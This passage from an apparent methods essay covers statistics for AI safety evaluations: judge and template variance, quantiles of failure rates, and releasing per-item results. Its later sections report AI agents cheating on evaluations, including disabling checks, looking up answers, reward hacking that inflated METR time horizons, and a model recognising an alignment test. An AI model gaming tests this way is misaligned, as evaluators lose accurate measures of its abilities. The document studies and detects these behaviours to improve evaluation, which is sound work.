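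Here σ²_item includes the randomness of a single response. The number of items appears only in the first term, so adding items cannot reduce the error from the template or the judge.

Suppose a model has a harmful rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between templates and 3 points between judges. Each request goes to the model once, and in designs with five templates, each template gets a fifth of the requests.

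| Requests | Templates | Judges | Usual standard error | Standard error with all three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 2.1 points | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |

Adding two judges helps more here than using ten times as many requests. The extra templates require no extra responses because the requests are split among them, but with 40 requests per template, the rate for any single template has a standard error of 4.7 points. Comparing templates requires sending every request in every template.

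A judge's strictness can also vary with the item or the model. Two judges may be equally strict overall but disagree about particular responses, and these disagreements average out over many items. But if a judge is harsher on one model's style of writing, adding items will not remove that bias, which is especially damaging when the test is meant to rank models.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this second kind of interaction on general chat quality. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) from 0 to 5. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between systems divided by that variance plus the error variance, and 0.8 is the conventional minimum. With one judge and unlimited items, the coefficient cannot exceed

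σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×judge)

On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges in the universe and 0.798 with only the six current ones. A benchmark's reliability thus depends partly on which judges the researcher considers acceptable.

In a comparison of 11 systems, asking judges to pick the better of two responses instead of scoring each one raised the ceiling to 0.986. But the system whose response was shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so judges need to see each pair in both orders. This method suits comparing the safety of two models, but it cannot measure how often either model responds harmfully.

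Gringras estimated a coefficient of 0.251 for a composite of four safety benchmarks, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval runs from useless to very good, which is reason enough not to approve or reject a model based on such a composite.

### How Messing divides the variance

Messing applied the theory to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which funded the work. Four models each responded to 36 requests, and three responses were dropped, leaving 141. Three judge models each scored every response eight times at each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, producing 50,760 verdicts.

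In the May 2026 version, the largest part of the variance, 43.9%, came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5%. Judges called 94% of the responses safe, and most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline ones. When the analysis uses the log-odds scale, the share from disagreement over particular responses rises to 87%, but the components rank in the same order.

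A factor that explains little of the variance can still change the average a lot, so Messing's conclusion that prompt engineering is not the bottleneck is compatible with Zhang's 24-point range. For DeepSeek V3, the variance between Zhang's 12 sets of instructions is about 4% of the variance of a single harmful-or-safe verdict. Single verdicts vary mostly because the responses differ, and those differences average out over 400 requests. A set of instructions applies to all 400, so its effect remains in the average. In Gringras's data, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance, yet one scaffold lowered average safety by 7.3 points. A paper that reports shares of variance should therefore also give the standard deviation of the average across templates and across judges.

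In the May version's demonstrations, the usual standard errors were 40% to 60% smaller than ones that included every measured source of variation, so a correct interval would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. These figures come from a handful of datasets, and the safety test used three judges, which is enough for only a rough estimate of how much judges vary.

A confidence interval computed from one judge and one prompt wording becomes less reliable as the test grows. Messing took 4,676 comparisons from Arena and treated the average over three judges and five wordings as the true value. The usual 95% interval from one judge and one wording covered that value reasonably well with 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because it had narrowed around the result from that one judge and wording.

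A smaller design can sometimes reduce this uncertainty almost as much as the full one. For AILuminate, using three judges and three prompt wordings cut the projected standard error by 49% and took nine times the resources of the simplest design. The full design took 120 times as much and cut the error by only a further 3%. In the May version of the paper, doubling the number of items gave the largest gain, while a later revision ranks averaging over judges first. A team is better off running a pilot on its own test than copying either ranking.

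Anand objects that Messing's analysis treats the item, not the model, as the thing being measured, and is therefore about annotation quality. The objection is fair when ranking models, since Messing acknowledges that the analysis does not capture interactions between models and judges. It matters less when a developer wants an error bar for one model's rate of harmful outputs.

### Why the count has to accompany the range

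The simplest way to show sensitivity to the setup is to give the lowest and highest results. But the gap between them grows with the number of setups tried. If the results for different templates follow a bell curve, the gap averages:

| Templates tried | Average gap, in standard deviations | Average gap if the standard deviation is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 1.7 | 6.8 points |
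| 5 | 2.3 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 | 12.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 | 14.9 points |

A paper with ten templates will therefore tend to report a gap almost twice as wide as a paper with three, even if their models are equally sensitive. Readers can compare the papers only if both report a standard deviation, which does not grow systematically with the number of templates.

Randomness in the responses also widens the gap. If model B complies with each request 10% of the time under all five templates, its highest and lowest compliance rates on 200 requests will still differ by about 4.9 percentage points on average. A researcher can measure this noise by sampling repeated responses to the same prompt, then subtract its variance from the variance between templates.

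For five templates, a paper could write: "The attack success rate averaged 10% over five templates (6%, 8%, 9%, 11% and 16%; standard deviation 3.8 points), on the same 200 requests with one judge." If the noise in each template's rate has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the differences between templates have a standard deviation of about √(3.8² − 2.1²), or 3.2 points. Five values give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval for the 3.8 that runs from 2.3 to 10.9 points, which is another reason to print every value.

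The count has to include setups that the team tried and dropped. Messing describes an extreme case in which Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Arena before launch and published only the top scorer. The expected gain from choosing the best of K results is the standard deviation times the average maximum of K standard normal values, which is about 1.5 standard deviations for ten tries. A developer who used only the most lenient of Zhang's 12 sets of instructions would report 13.3% for DeepSeek V3, about half the average of 26.2%.

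### A sample of templates or a fixed list

The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy applies to templates as well as items. If a claim covers only the five templates that a benchmark prescribes, the error bar excludes the spread between them and comes from resampling only the test cases. Messing notes this for a fixed panel of judges and wordings.

A claim about untested wordings needs an interval that accounts for variation between templates. In the five-template example, a t-interval based on the five results runs from 5.3% to 14.7%, which does not yet account for new requests. This interval is valid only if the templates represent the wordings people will use. Five paraphrases by one author may share that author's habits, so it helps to have several people write them, or to generate them with a language model and publish the instructions.

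Judges are even harder to treat as a random sample because there are few good ones and many come from the same developers. Anand found that open-weight judges disagreed roughly twice as much between model families as within them. Three judges from one family therefore provide less of a check than three from different families. When there are so few judges, the clearest report names each one and gives its result.

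### When the worst template should be the headline

The right summary depends on who chooses the prompt wording in real use. If users will phrase their requests in many ways, the average over templates is the natural main result. If the developer fixes the wording, as with a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), the result for that wording matters most.

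An attacker can pick whichever template works best, so for jailbreaks the highest success rate across templates is the better headline figure. Even that may be too low, because an attacker can also switch templates between requests. Suppose five templates each succeed on 20 of 200 requests. If they all succeed on the same 20, switching gains nothing, but if each succeeds on a different 20, the attacker can get harmful answers to half the requests. The paper should therefore also report the share of requests that succeed under at least one template. Adding templates can raise both figures but never lower them, so they are lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

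Reporting the worst case makes sense for prompt templates because an attacker can choose them, but an attacker doesn't choose the judge. The judge that reports the most harm may also be flagging harmless responses, so agreement with human labels is a better reason to put one judge's result in the headline.

The worst template's measured success rate is also subject to regression to the mean. If ten templates all have a true success rate of 10% against model B, the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 13.3%, so the headline rate should come from a rerun of that template.

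## Quantiles and other summaries of the spread across items

An item's failure rate is the share of responses to it that are harmful. A paper that compares a dozen models rarely has room for a dozen plots of these rates with one point per item, but it can report a few numbers per model that describe how the rates are spread.

### Median, upper quantiles, worst tenth and cumulative curve

Half the items have failure rates at or below the median, and 90% have rates at or below the 90th percentile (the 0.9 quantile). The worst-tenth average is the mean rate of the 10% of items that fail most often. With their true failure rates, models A, B and C look like this:

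| Model | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always fails on 10% of requests) | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| B (fails 10% of the time on every request) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C (fails half the time on 20% of requests) | 10% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Model A's 90th percentile depends on the software, because exactly 90% of its requests never fail. In R, the "type 1" definition gives 0%, while the default, type 7, interpolates and gives 10%. The worst-tenth average does not have this jump. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026), a statistics paper, states the definition it uses, which is good practice.

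A cumulative curve shows the share of items whose failure rate exceeds each value from 0% to 100%. Model A's curve stays at 10% of items across the whole range. Model B's stays at 100% of items up to a failure rate of 10%, and model C's stays at 20% of items up to a failure rate of 50%, after which each drops to zero. The area under a model's curve always equals its mean failure rate, which is 10% for all three models.

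A table can report a few points from the curve. Larsen gave each prompt a stability score, the share of its 20 responses that received the most common label. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude as the judge, 17.6% of prompts scored below 0.9, 10.4% below 0.8 and 6.2% below 0.7. The median score was 1.0, so reporting only the median would hide these lower scores.

### Why one pass-or-fail response is not enough

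With one response per item, each item's observed failure rate is either 0% or 100%. The median of these rates is 0% whenever fewer than half the items fail, so it gives no information beyond the mean.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, show that with t responses per item, the results depend on the items' failure rates p only through the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t. One response per item gives only the mean failure rate. Two also give the average of p², which is the share of items that fail both times: 10% for model A, 1% for model B and 5% for model C. This distinguishes the three models, but many other distributions have the same two averages and different quantiles.

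Graded scores carry more information per response. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language-model judges graded each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and a formula combined the grades into a risk score with no upper limit. The paper reports each model's mean score and the average over its worst 5% of prompts, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk.

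The results of Abhishek and colleagues give limited support to their argument that means hide large differences in worst-case behavior. Ranking the models by tail average instead of mean only swaps two adjacent models, Gemini 1.5 Pro (mean 0.46, tail 3.50) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mean 0.45, tail 3.78). Whenever two models' tail averages differ by more than a factor of two, their means differ by at least a factor of 2.8. The tail average still shows how severe the worst responses were. Two of the judges were also tested models, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest risk.

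Because graded scores carry more information, researchers may be tempted to stop a test too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once its estimates are precise enough. In trials with 200 items and ten responses each, tests with continuous scores could have stopped after 54 to 142 of the 2,000 planned responses, with little change in the average. Tests with pass-or-fail scores saved less, though they also used different tasks and models. But 54 responses cover at most 54 of the 200 items, so a test stopped that early could miss most of the worst tenth of items.

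### How sampling noise inflates the upper quantiles

Take 100 items that all fail 10% of the time, and collect five responses to each. The expected results are:

| Failures in five responses | Observed failure rate | Expected number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 |
| 1 | 20% | 33 |
| 2 | 40% | 7 |
| 3 or more | 60% or more | 1 |

About 92 items have an observed rate of 20% or less, so the 90th percentile is 20%. The 95th is 40%, and the worst tenth of items average 38%. A reader would conclude that some requests are far more dangerous than others, although all the items have the same true rate. The median is too low, at 0% instead of 10%. The 90th percentile is also unstable and would be 40% in about a fifth of repetitions.

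More responses reduce the inflation slowly:

| Responses per item | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 38% |
| 10 | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| 50 | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| True value | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Graded scores have the same problem when each item has only one response, because the worst tenth will include items that happened to get an unusually bad response.

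Measuring rare failures takes far more responses per item. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries from five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries under greedy decoding, but to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 responses. A cumulative curve of failure rates needs a logarithmic axis when the rates differ by factors of thousands.

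Another method is importance sampling, in which the researcher uses a steering vector to make the model more likely to answer harmfully, then samples from this altered model. The researcher weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside auditors cannot use it on most commercial models.

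### Correcting the spread with a hierarchical model

Hierarchical models, such as the mixed models described earlier, can correct this inflation because they estimate all the items' failure rates together. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a beta-binomial version for accuracy scores. It assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. If an item failed x times in t responses, its estimated rate is

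(a + x) / (a + b + t)

This pulls every estimate towards the overall mean, a/(a + b). When the items hardly differ, a and b are large and the pull is strong, so the 100 identical items would all get estimates near 10%.

However, the quantiles of these corrected estimates are too low when the items really do differ. Suppose model D's failure rates follow a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 9, which also has a mean of 10%. An item with two failures in five gets an estimate of 3/15, or 20%. With five responses per item, the summaries are:

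| Model D | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 0% | 40% | 40% | 47% |
| Corrected estimates | 7% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| True rates | 7% | 23% | 28% | 30% |

The corrected estimates are best guesses for individual items, and they vary less than the true rates do. *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) raises the same problem with educational researchers' histograms of students' estimated abilities. To avoid this, the researcher can draw many plausible sets of failure rates from the fitted model, calculate the quantile within each set and then average the results. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* uses this order of steps. Another option is the "triple-goal" estimates that Shen and Louis introduced in 1998,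 which adjust the individual estimates so that their spread is also about right. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) warns that these depend heavily on the assumed distribution, which would be a problem for model C, for example, because no beta distribution resembles its failure rates.

The method of Tian and colleagues assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It estimates the averages of p, p² and so on from the data, then finds a distribution that matches them. With enough items, its error (the average gap between the true and estimated rates after sorting both) shrinks in proportion to 1/t, compared with 1/√t for the observed rates. But the number of items needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with t, so it is of little use for a test with 100 items. Tian and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error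 of any method. With five responses per item, no method can guarantee an expected error below 5 percentage points, however many items there are.

Correcting the spread requires a model that shares information between items. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each prompt its own independent prior, then calculates probabilities for summaries such as the lowest refusal rate on any prompt, or the number of prompts with a refusal rate above a chosen threshold. The paper applies this to GPT-4o mini's refusals of 100 harmful prompts. The approach is simple, but the result for the lowest refusal rate can depend heavily on the prior.

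Suppose a model is given 100 prompts once each and refuses every time. With uniform priors, the median estimate for the lowest refusal rate on any prompt is 8%. It rises to 64% with ten refusals out of ten on every prompt, and to 95% with 100 out of 100. The model always refuses in all three cases, so the low estimates come entirely from the prior and the number of responses.

### Extreme quantiles from few items

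Even if a researcher knew every item's failure rate exactly, the items would still be a sample, so the population's percentiles would be uncertain. For 100 randomly drawn items, a 95% interval for the population's 90th percentile runs from the 17th-worst item to the fifth-worst. For model D, those items have failure rates of roughly 18% and 28%. The interval for the 95th percentile runs from the 11th-worst item to the second-worst. The interval for the 99th percentile has no usable upper limit, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 items lies above that percentile.

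The average over the worst tenth of items depends on only ten items if the test has 100, and on five if it has 50. Abhishek and colleagues had about 45 prompts in each model's worst 5%, but still could not separate some neighboring models using bootstrap intervals. They therefore group the models into risk tiers instead of ranking them.

The cumulative curve can also help predict the worst case on new queries. If a share F of queries have failure rates at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher rate is 1 − F^n. For example, if 1% of queries have failure rates above the threshold, that chance is 63% for 100 new queries.

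Angell and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on 7,725 queries, made by wording 309 requests in 25 ways each. They used 30% of the queries to predict the other 70% and found that it worked well. But a random split puts wordings of almost every request in both parts, so the test supports predictions about new wordings more than about new requests.

### The interquartile mean and performance profiles

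Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, similarly had to summarize scores across many tasks. They typically trained an agent three to ten times on each of several dozen video games and reported the mean or median score over the games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) criticized both summaries in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. One game can dominate the mean, as when two agents scored more than 50 times the human level on a single Atari game. The median would not change if an agent scored zero on nearly half the games, and it is also noisy and biased when there are few runs.

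Their alternative, the interquartile mean, discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. It gave much narrower intervals than the median. They also recommended performance profiles, which plot the share of runs scoring above each level, with a confidence band. Later papers, including *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), adopted both tools.

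Trimming may be justified in some safety comparisons. On a graded scale with no upper limit, such as the one in *SHARP*, a few extreme scores can determine which of two models looks better. Those scores may come from a faulty item or a judging error, and trimming them would make the comparison more stable.

But the trimmed items may be the ones that matter most for safety. If an update raised the failure rate on the ten worst of 100 requests from 20% to 80%, the mean would rise by 6 points and the interquartile mean would not change. The original reason for trimming is also weaker here, because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so no single item can dominate the mean as that Atari game did. With pass-or-fail scores, the interquartile mean over all responses is 0% whenever fewer than a quarter of them fail, so models A, B and C would all get a perfect score. The interquartile mean should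 therefore never be the headline result of a safety test.

Another of their measures, the optimality gap, suits safety better. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. The equivalent for a safety test is the average amount by which items' failure rates exceed a tolerated rate. With a tolerance of 5%, this average is 9.5 percentage points for model A, 5 for model B and 9 for model C.

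Performance profiles are easier to adapt to safety experiments and need only one change. A profile of single pass-or-fail responses shows only the overall rate, so a safety paper has to plot each item's failure rate instead. Agarwal and colleagues warn that profiles of averages over a few runs are biased. This is the same inflation as in the example of 100 identical items.

### Fitting the summary into one row

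The mean still belongs in the row because it determines how many failures to expect in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses from each model across 90 prompts, then multiplied the average failure rate by the expected number of queries to estimate incidents. The upper quantile and worst-tenth average show how unevenly those incidents would fall across requests.

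The row for model D could look like the one below. The 95% interval treats the requests as a random sample, and the last three columns come from the beta-binomial model. A caption should say so, because the observed rates would give 0%, 40% and 47% in those columns.

| Model | Requests × responses | Mean harmful rate (95% interval) | Median | 90th percentile | Worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
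| D | 100 × 5 | 10.0% (6.9% to 13.1%) | 7% | 23% | 30% |

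## Releasing per-item outputs

A reader with a file of the individual results could work out model D's failure rate on weapons requests and the rate a stricter judge would have found. The summary row gives neither. Researchers usually have such a file, because they must collect and score every response before averaging the scores.

### What one record contains

The most useful release has one record for each response. For the earlier test of 500 prompts (50 requests in ten wordings each), one record could look like this:

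| Field | Example entry | What a reader needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Item identifier | request-17-wording-3 | Matching scores on the same item across conditions |
| Cluster | request-17 | Calculating clustered standard errors |
| Exact prompt | Full text, including the system prompt and template | Rerunning the item and deciding whether it is really harmful |
| Model version and settings | Dated model name, temperature 1.0, token limit | Telling a change in the model from a change in the setup |
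| Sampling seed or response number | 2 | Separating variation between responses from variation between items |
| Response | Full text | Rescoring |
| Verdict | Harmful | Recalculating the published rate |
| Judge version | Dated model name and full instructions | Knowing whether two sets of verdicts are comparable |

For an agent, the response is a transcript of every message, tool call and result. The file should also record each missing response and the reason it is missing, such as a content filter.

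### What readers can do with the records

With per-item outputs, readers can recalculate the error bars using clusters they choose and count results in whatever unit they need. For Claude 2, these outputs would have shown how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which Kaur could not calculate from the model card.

Another lab could also compare its own model with the published results by sending it the same 500 prompts and subtracting the scores item by item. It wouldn't need access to the original model, which the developer may have retired. It should rescore both sets of responses with one judge, because otherwise a difference between the judges could look like a difference between the models.

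Rescoring also shows how far off the original judge was. Suppose the judge marked 60 of the 500 responses as harmful, a rate of 12%. A reader checks all 60 by hand and agrees with 54. The reader then checks a random 100 of the 440 "safe" responses and finds five harmful ones, which suggests about 22 among the 440. The corrected rate is (54 + 22)/500, or 15.2%. The Wilson interval for five in 100 gives a range of 12.7% to 20.6% for the corrected rate. The check requires reading 160 responses, and the model doesn't have to generate any new ones.

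A single response can expose a broken scorer. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes a task from WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. The task asked how long a route would take. An agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and the scorer accepted it, although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

With results from many models, reviewers can use statistics to choose which items to read first. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the usual assumption that a model's average score summarizes its performance. That assumption implies a range of expected values for each item's statistics, and experts review the items that fall outside it. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty, but this best-case figure does not measure how many faulty questions the method missed.

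### The case for standard releases

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, want researchers to publish item-level data by default, wherever law and ethics allow. They argue that nobody can tell from an average whether a higher score reflects a better model, a test that has become too easy, or test questions that leaked into the training data. To show that such releases are feasible, they built OpenEval, a public archive that stores item-level data in a single format. As of the paper's current version, it holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The OpenEval website lists several safety benchmarks, including Do-Not-Answer and SALAD-Bench.

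One of their analyses calculates each item's discrimination, which is the correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the total score on all the others. A good question should be easier for models that do well on the rest of the test. They applied this to 567 questions from MMLU, using 66 models, and to 1,000 questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using 72 newer models. One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84. Others were near zero or negative, and models that did well on the rest of the test were more likely to get the negative ones wrong. MMLU-Pro had fewer questions with near-zero or negative discrimination, as its designers intended, but the different sets of models may explain part of the improvement.

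In a safety test, a negative value would indicate a request that cautious models answer and permissive ones refuse. The request may be harmless, or the judge may be misreading the answers. The calculation is impossible for a request that every model refuses. It also needs results from many models, so a shared archive helps. Jiang and colleagues caution that models with shared training data or ancestry are not independent.

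In their second analysis, they looked for groups of items on which the same models tend to succeed. They used a task from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests. In this task, a model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then has to say what Emily fears. The items fell into three groups that closely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, 326 of the 332 "wolf" items were in another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items were in the third. The scores therefore partly measure which animal a model tends to name, as well as its ability to reason. A model might have such a tendency, for instance, because wolves are frightening in ordinary life. A safety benchmark could have a similar fault if models reacted to particular words in the requests instead of the harm.

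### The Every Eval Ever format

*Every Eval Ever* is more flexible and accepts results from published papers and leaderboards as well as from evaluation software. Each result has a summary file. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, this file records who produced the result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. It specifies whether lower is better, because a score of 0.31 is good on some tests and bad on others.

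The item-level records go in an optional companion file. The project's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists these main fields:

- an identifier for the item, the model and the evaluation
- the input and the reference answer
- the model's output, or the full sequence of messages and tool calls for a conversation or an agent
- how the software extracted the answer from the output
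- the score, and whether the answer was correct
- optionally, the number of tokens used and performance measurements

Converters produce these files from the logs of three common evaluation tools. One of these tools, lm-evaluation-harness, saves item-level records only if the researcher turns that option on, so it is easy to end up with only the summary.

In the archive's results for GAIA, an agent benchmark, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini all have an accuracy of 0.115, which matches three correct answers out of 26. Readers need the companion files to find out whether the models solved the same three tasks.

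Neither format is quite ready for safety tests. The example records for both lack a cluster label, though a researcher could build one into the item identifier. OpenEval has fields for the judge model and its checklist, but in its example the judge is listed only as "gpt-4o", which could mean several versions. A safety team using Every Eval Ever would also need to explain whether "correct" means that the model refused.

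### When reading the outputs changes the result

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the transcripts of its past agent evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test implements it. The two kinds they found were solution contamination, where the model finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

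| Test | What the models did | Share of transcripts solved this way, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the server without exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

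*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains how CAISI used language models to review most of its transcripts because there were too many to read by hand. Each reviewer model received the transcript, the original score, a list of known ways to cheat with examples, and information about the intended solution. It returned a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages, which made human checks faster. CAISI counted a case if the reviewers' average confidence was at least 5. It deliberately started with reviewers that flagged cases too readily, because false alarms are easier to remove later than missed cases are to find.

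More recent rates are higher. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in 67 of 475 cybersecurity runs by GPT-5.4 (14.1%) and in 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are not directly comparable with CAISI's, because CAISI tested different models on different tasks and counted only cheating that led to a solution.

A few of these runs can change a headline result by a large factor. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the estimate for GPT-5.4 was initially about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, or getting credit through a shortcut in the task or scorer. When METR stopped counting those successes,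 the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR scores its runs. METR runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores.

The choice of how to score those runs had an even larger effect on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) published three estimates from the same data:

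| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate a dangerous ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for cheating. If the released file marks each flagged run, readers can apply whichever treatment suits their question. OpenAI similarly wants reports to show which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

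Reading transcripts can also show that a good safety score is weaker evidence of honest behavior than it looks. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly almost every time. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an alignment test, compared with 0% in a control condition.

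*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a sample scanner that labels an agent's refusal as none, partial or complete. It gives the example of an agent that refuses in its third message but continues with the task in its seventh. A judge that saw only the refusal would score this run as safe.

Public transcripts let outsiders find such problems after publication. SWE-bench hosts logs for the results on its leaderboard, and when users discovered that agents could find answers in a project's edit history, they checked the logs to see which results this had affected. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the same test without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing trial. That helps to catch cheating,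 but evaluators would also need transcripts of the failed trials to find tasks that a broken tool had made impossible.

Transcripts are a limited check on the test itself, because they can show that a model found a hidden answer but cannot reveal a loophole that none of the tested models used.

### Reasons to hold outputs back

The strongest objections to releasing outputs apply more to safety tests than to tests of ability. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the response is dangerous, and for biological or cyber risks the reference answers may be too. Publishing a jailbreak prompt with its success rate gives attackers a tested method. Even scores alone can help them. If model A's 20 bad requests came from a public test set, an attacker could see exactly which ones to send from a list of item numbers and verdicts.

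Public items can also end up in the training data of later models. A model could then refuse the exact requests in the test but still answer similar ones, which would make it look safer than it is. Agents can look up public items during a test. NIST cites a case in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered a model's performance by about 15%.

Jiang and colleagues reply that publishing items lets developers filter them out of training data, and that publishing responses helps outsiders investigate suspected leaks. The first point is true only of developers who want a clean test. The second is more persuasive, although Jiang and colleagues accept that signs of contamination in the responses justify an investigation but don't prove a leak.

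Prompts from real users may contain private information, and licenses or contracts can restrict what evaluators share. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

After the files are prepared, someone has to maintain the archive, correct errors and keep old versions available. Every Eval Ever keeps permanent snapshots of its archive, so a researcher can cite the data as they stood on a particular date. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that long-term funding and the effectiveness of their proposed safeguards are still open problems.

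### Graded disclosure

These objections are reasons to limit who sees what, not to publish only an average. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposed three levels of disclosure in 2026. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's innovation department, describes them:

1. The public gets enough to understand the result, without details that would help someone misuse a model.
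2. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls.
3. Developers can get the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so that they can fix them.

The institute recommends being as open as possible by default. If a dataset is hazardous, the evaluator would instead describe the items, explain how it created and validated them, and possibly publish some invented examples. The institute also recommends withholding part of every benchmark, and warns that this part may have to be large because developers can use the published items to generate similar training data.

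The three levels specify who gets access but leave open what the public version of a per-item file should contain. Several partial releases are possible, and each allows different checks:

| Release | What a reader can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average and number of items | The simple error bar | Clustering, changes on individual items, the judge |
| Scores under anonymous item and cluster identifiers | Clustered errors, paired differences between the published conditions, quantiles | Whether the items are valid and the verdicts right |
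| The same, with harm categories | Also the rates for each type of harm | The same |
| Full records for a random subset | The items and verdicts in the subset, and a rough error rate for the judge | Rare problems outside the subset |
| Full records for approved researchers | Everything, including rescoring | The public has to rely on those researchers |

Anonymous scores are worth releasing for safety tests because they support almost every calculation in the earlier sections and contain no harmful text. Their main limitation is that outsiders cannot pair them with results from their own models. The evaluator could fix this by running those models on the private items and returning the scores under the same identifiers.

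Each item must have the same identifier in every condition, but nobody should be able to work out the prompt from it. A hash, a code that software calculates from the text, is unsafe if the prompts come from a public list, because anyone can hash the list and match the codes. Assigning random identifiers and shuffling the items avoids this. Small categories can also reveal which prompts they contain, so an evaluator may need to merge them.

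METR publishes the raw data and analysis code for its time-horizon results but keeps some of the tasks private. Readers can recalculate the estimates but cannot judge whether the private tasks are fair.

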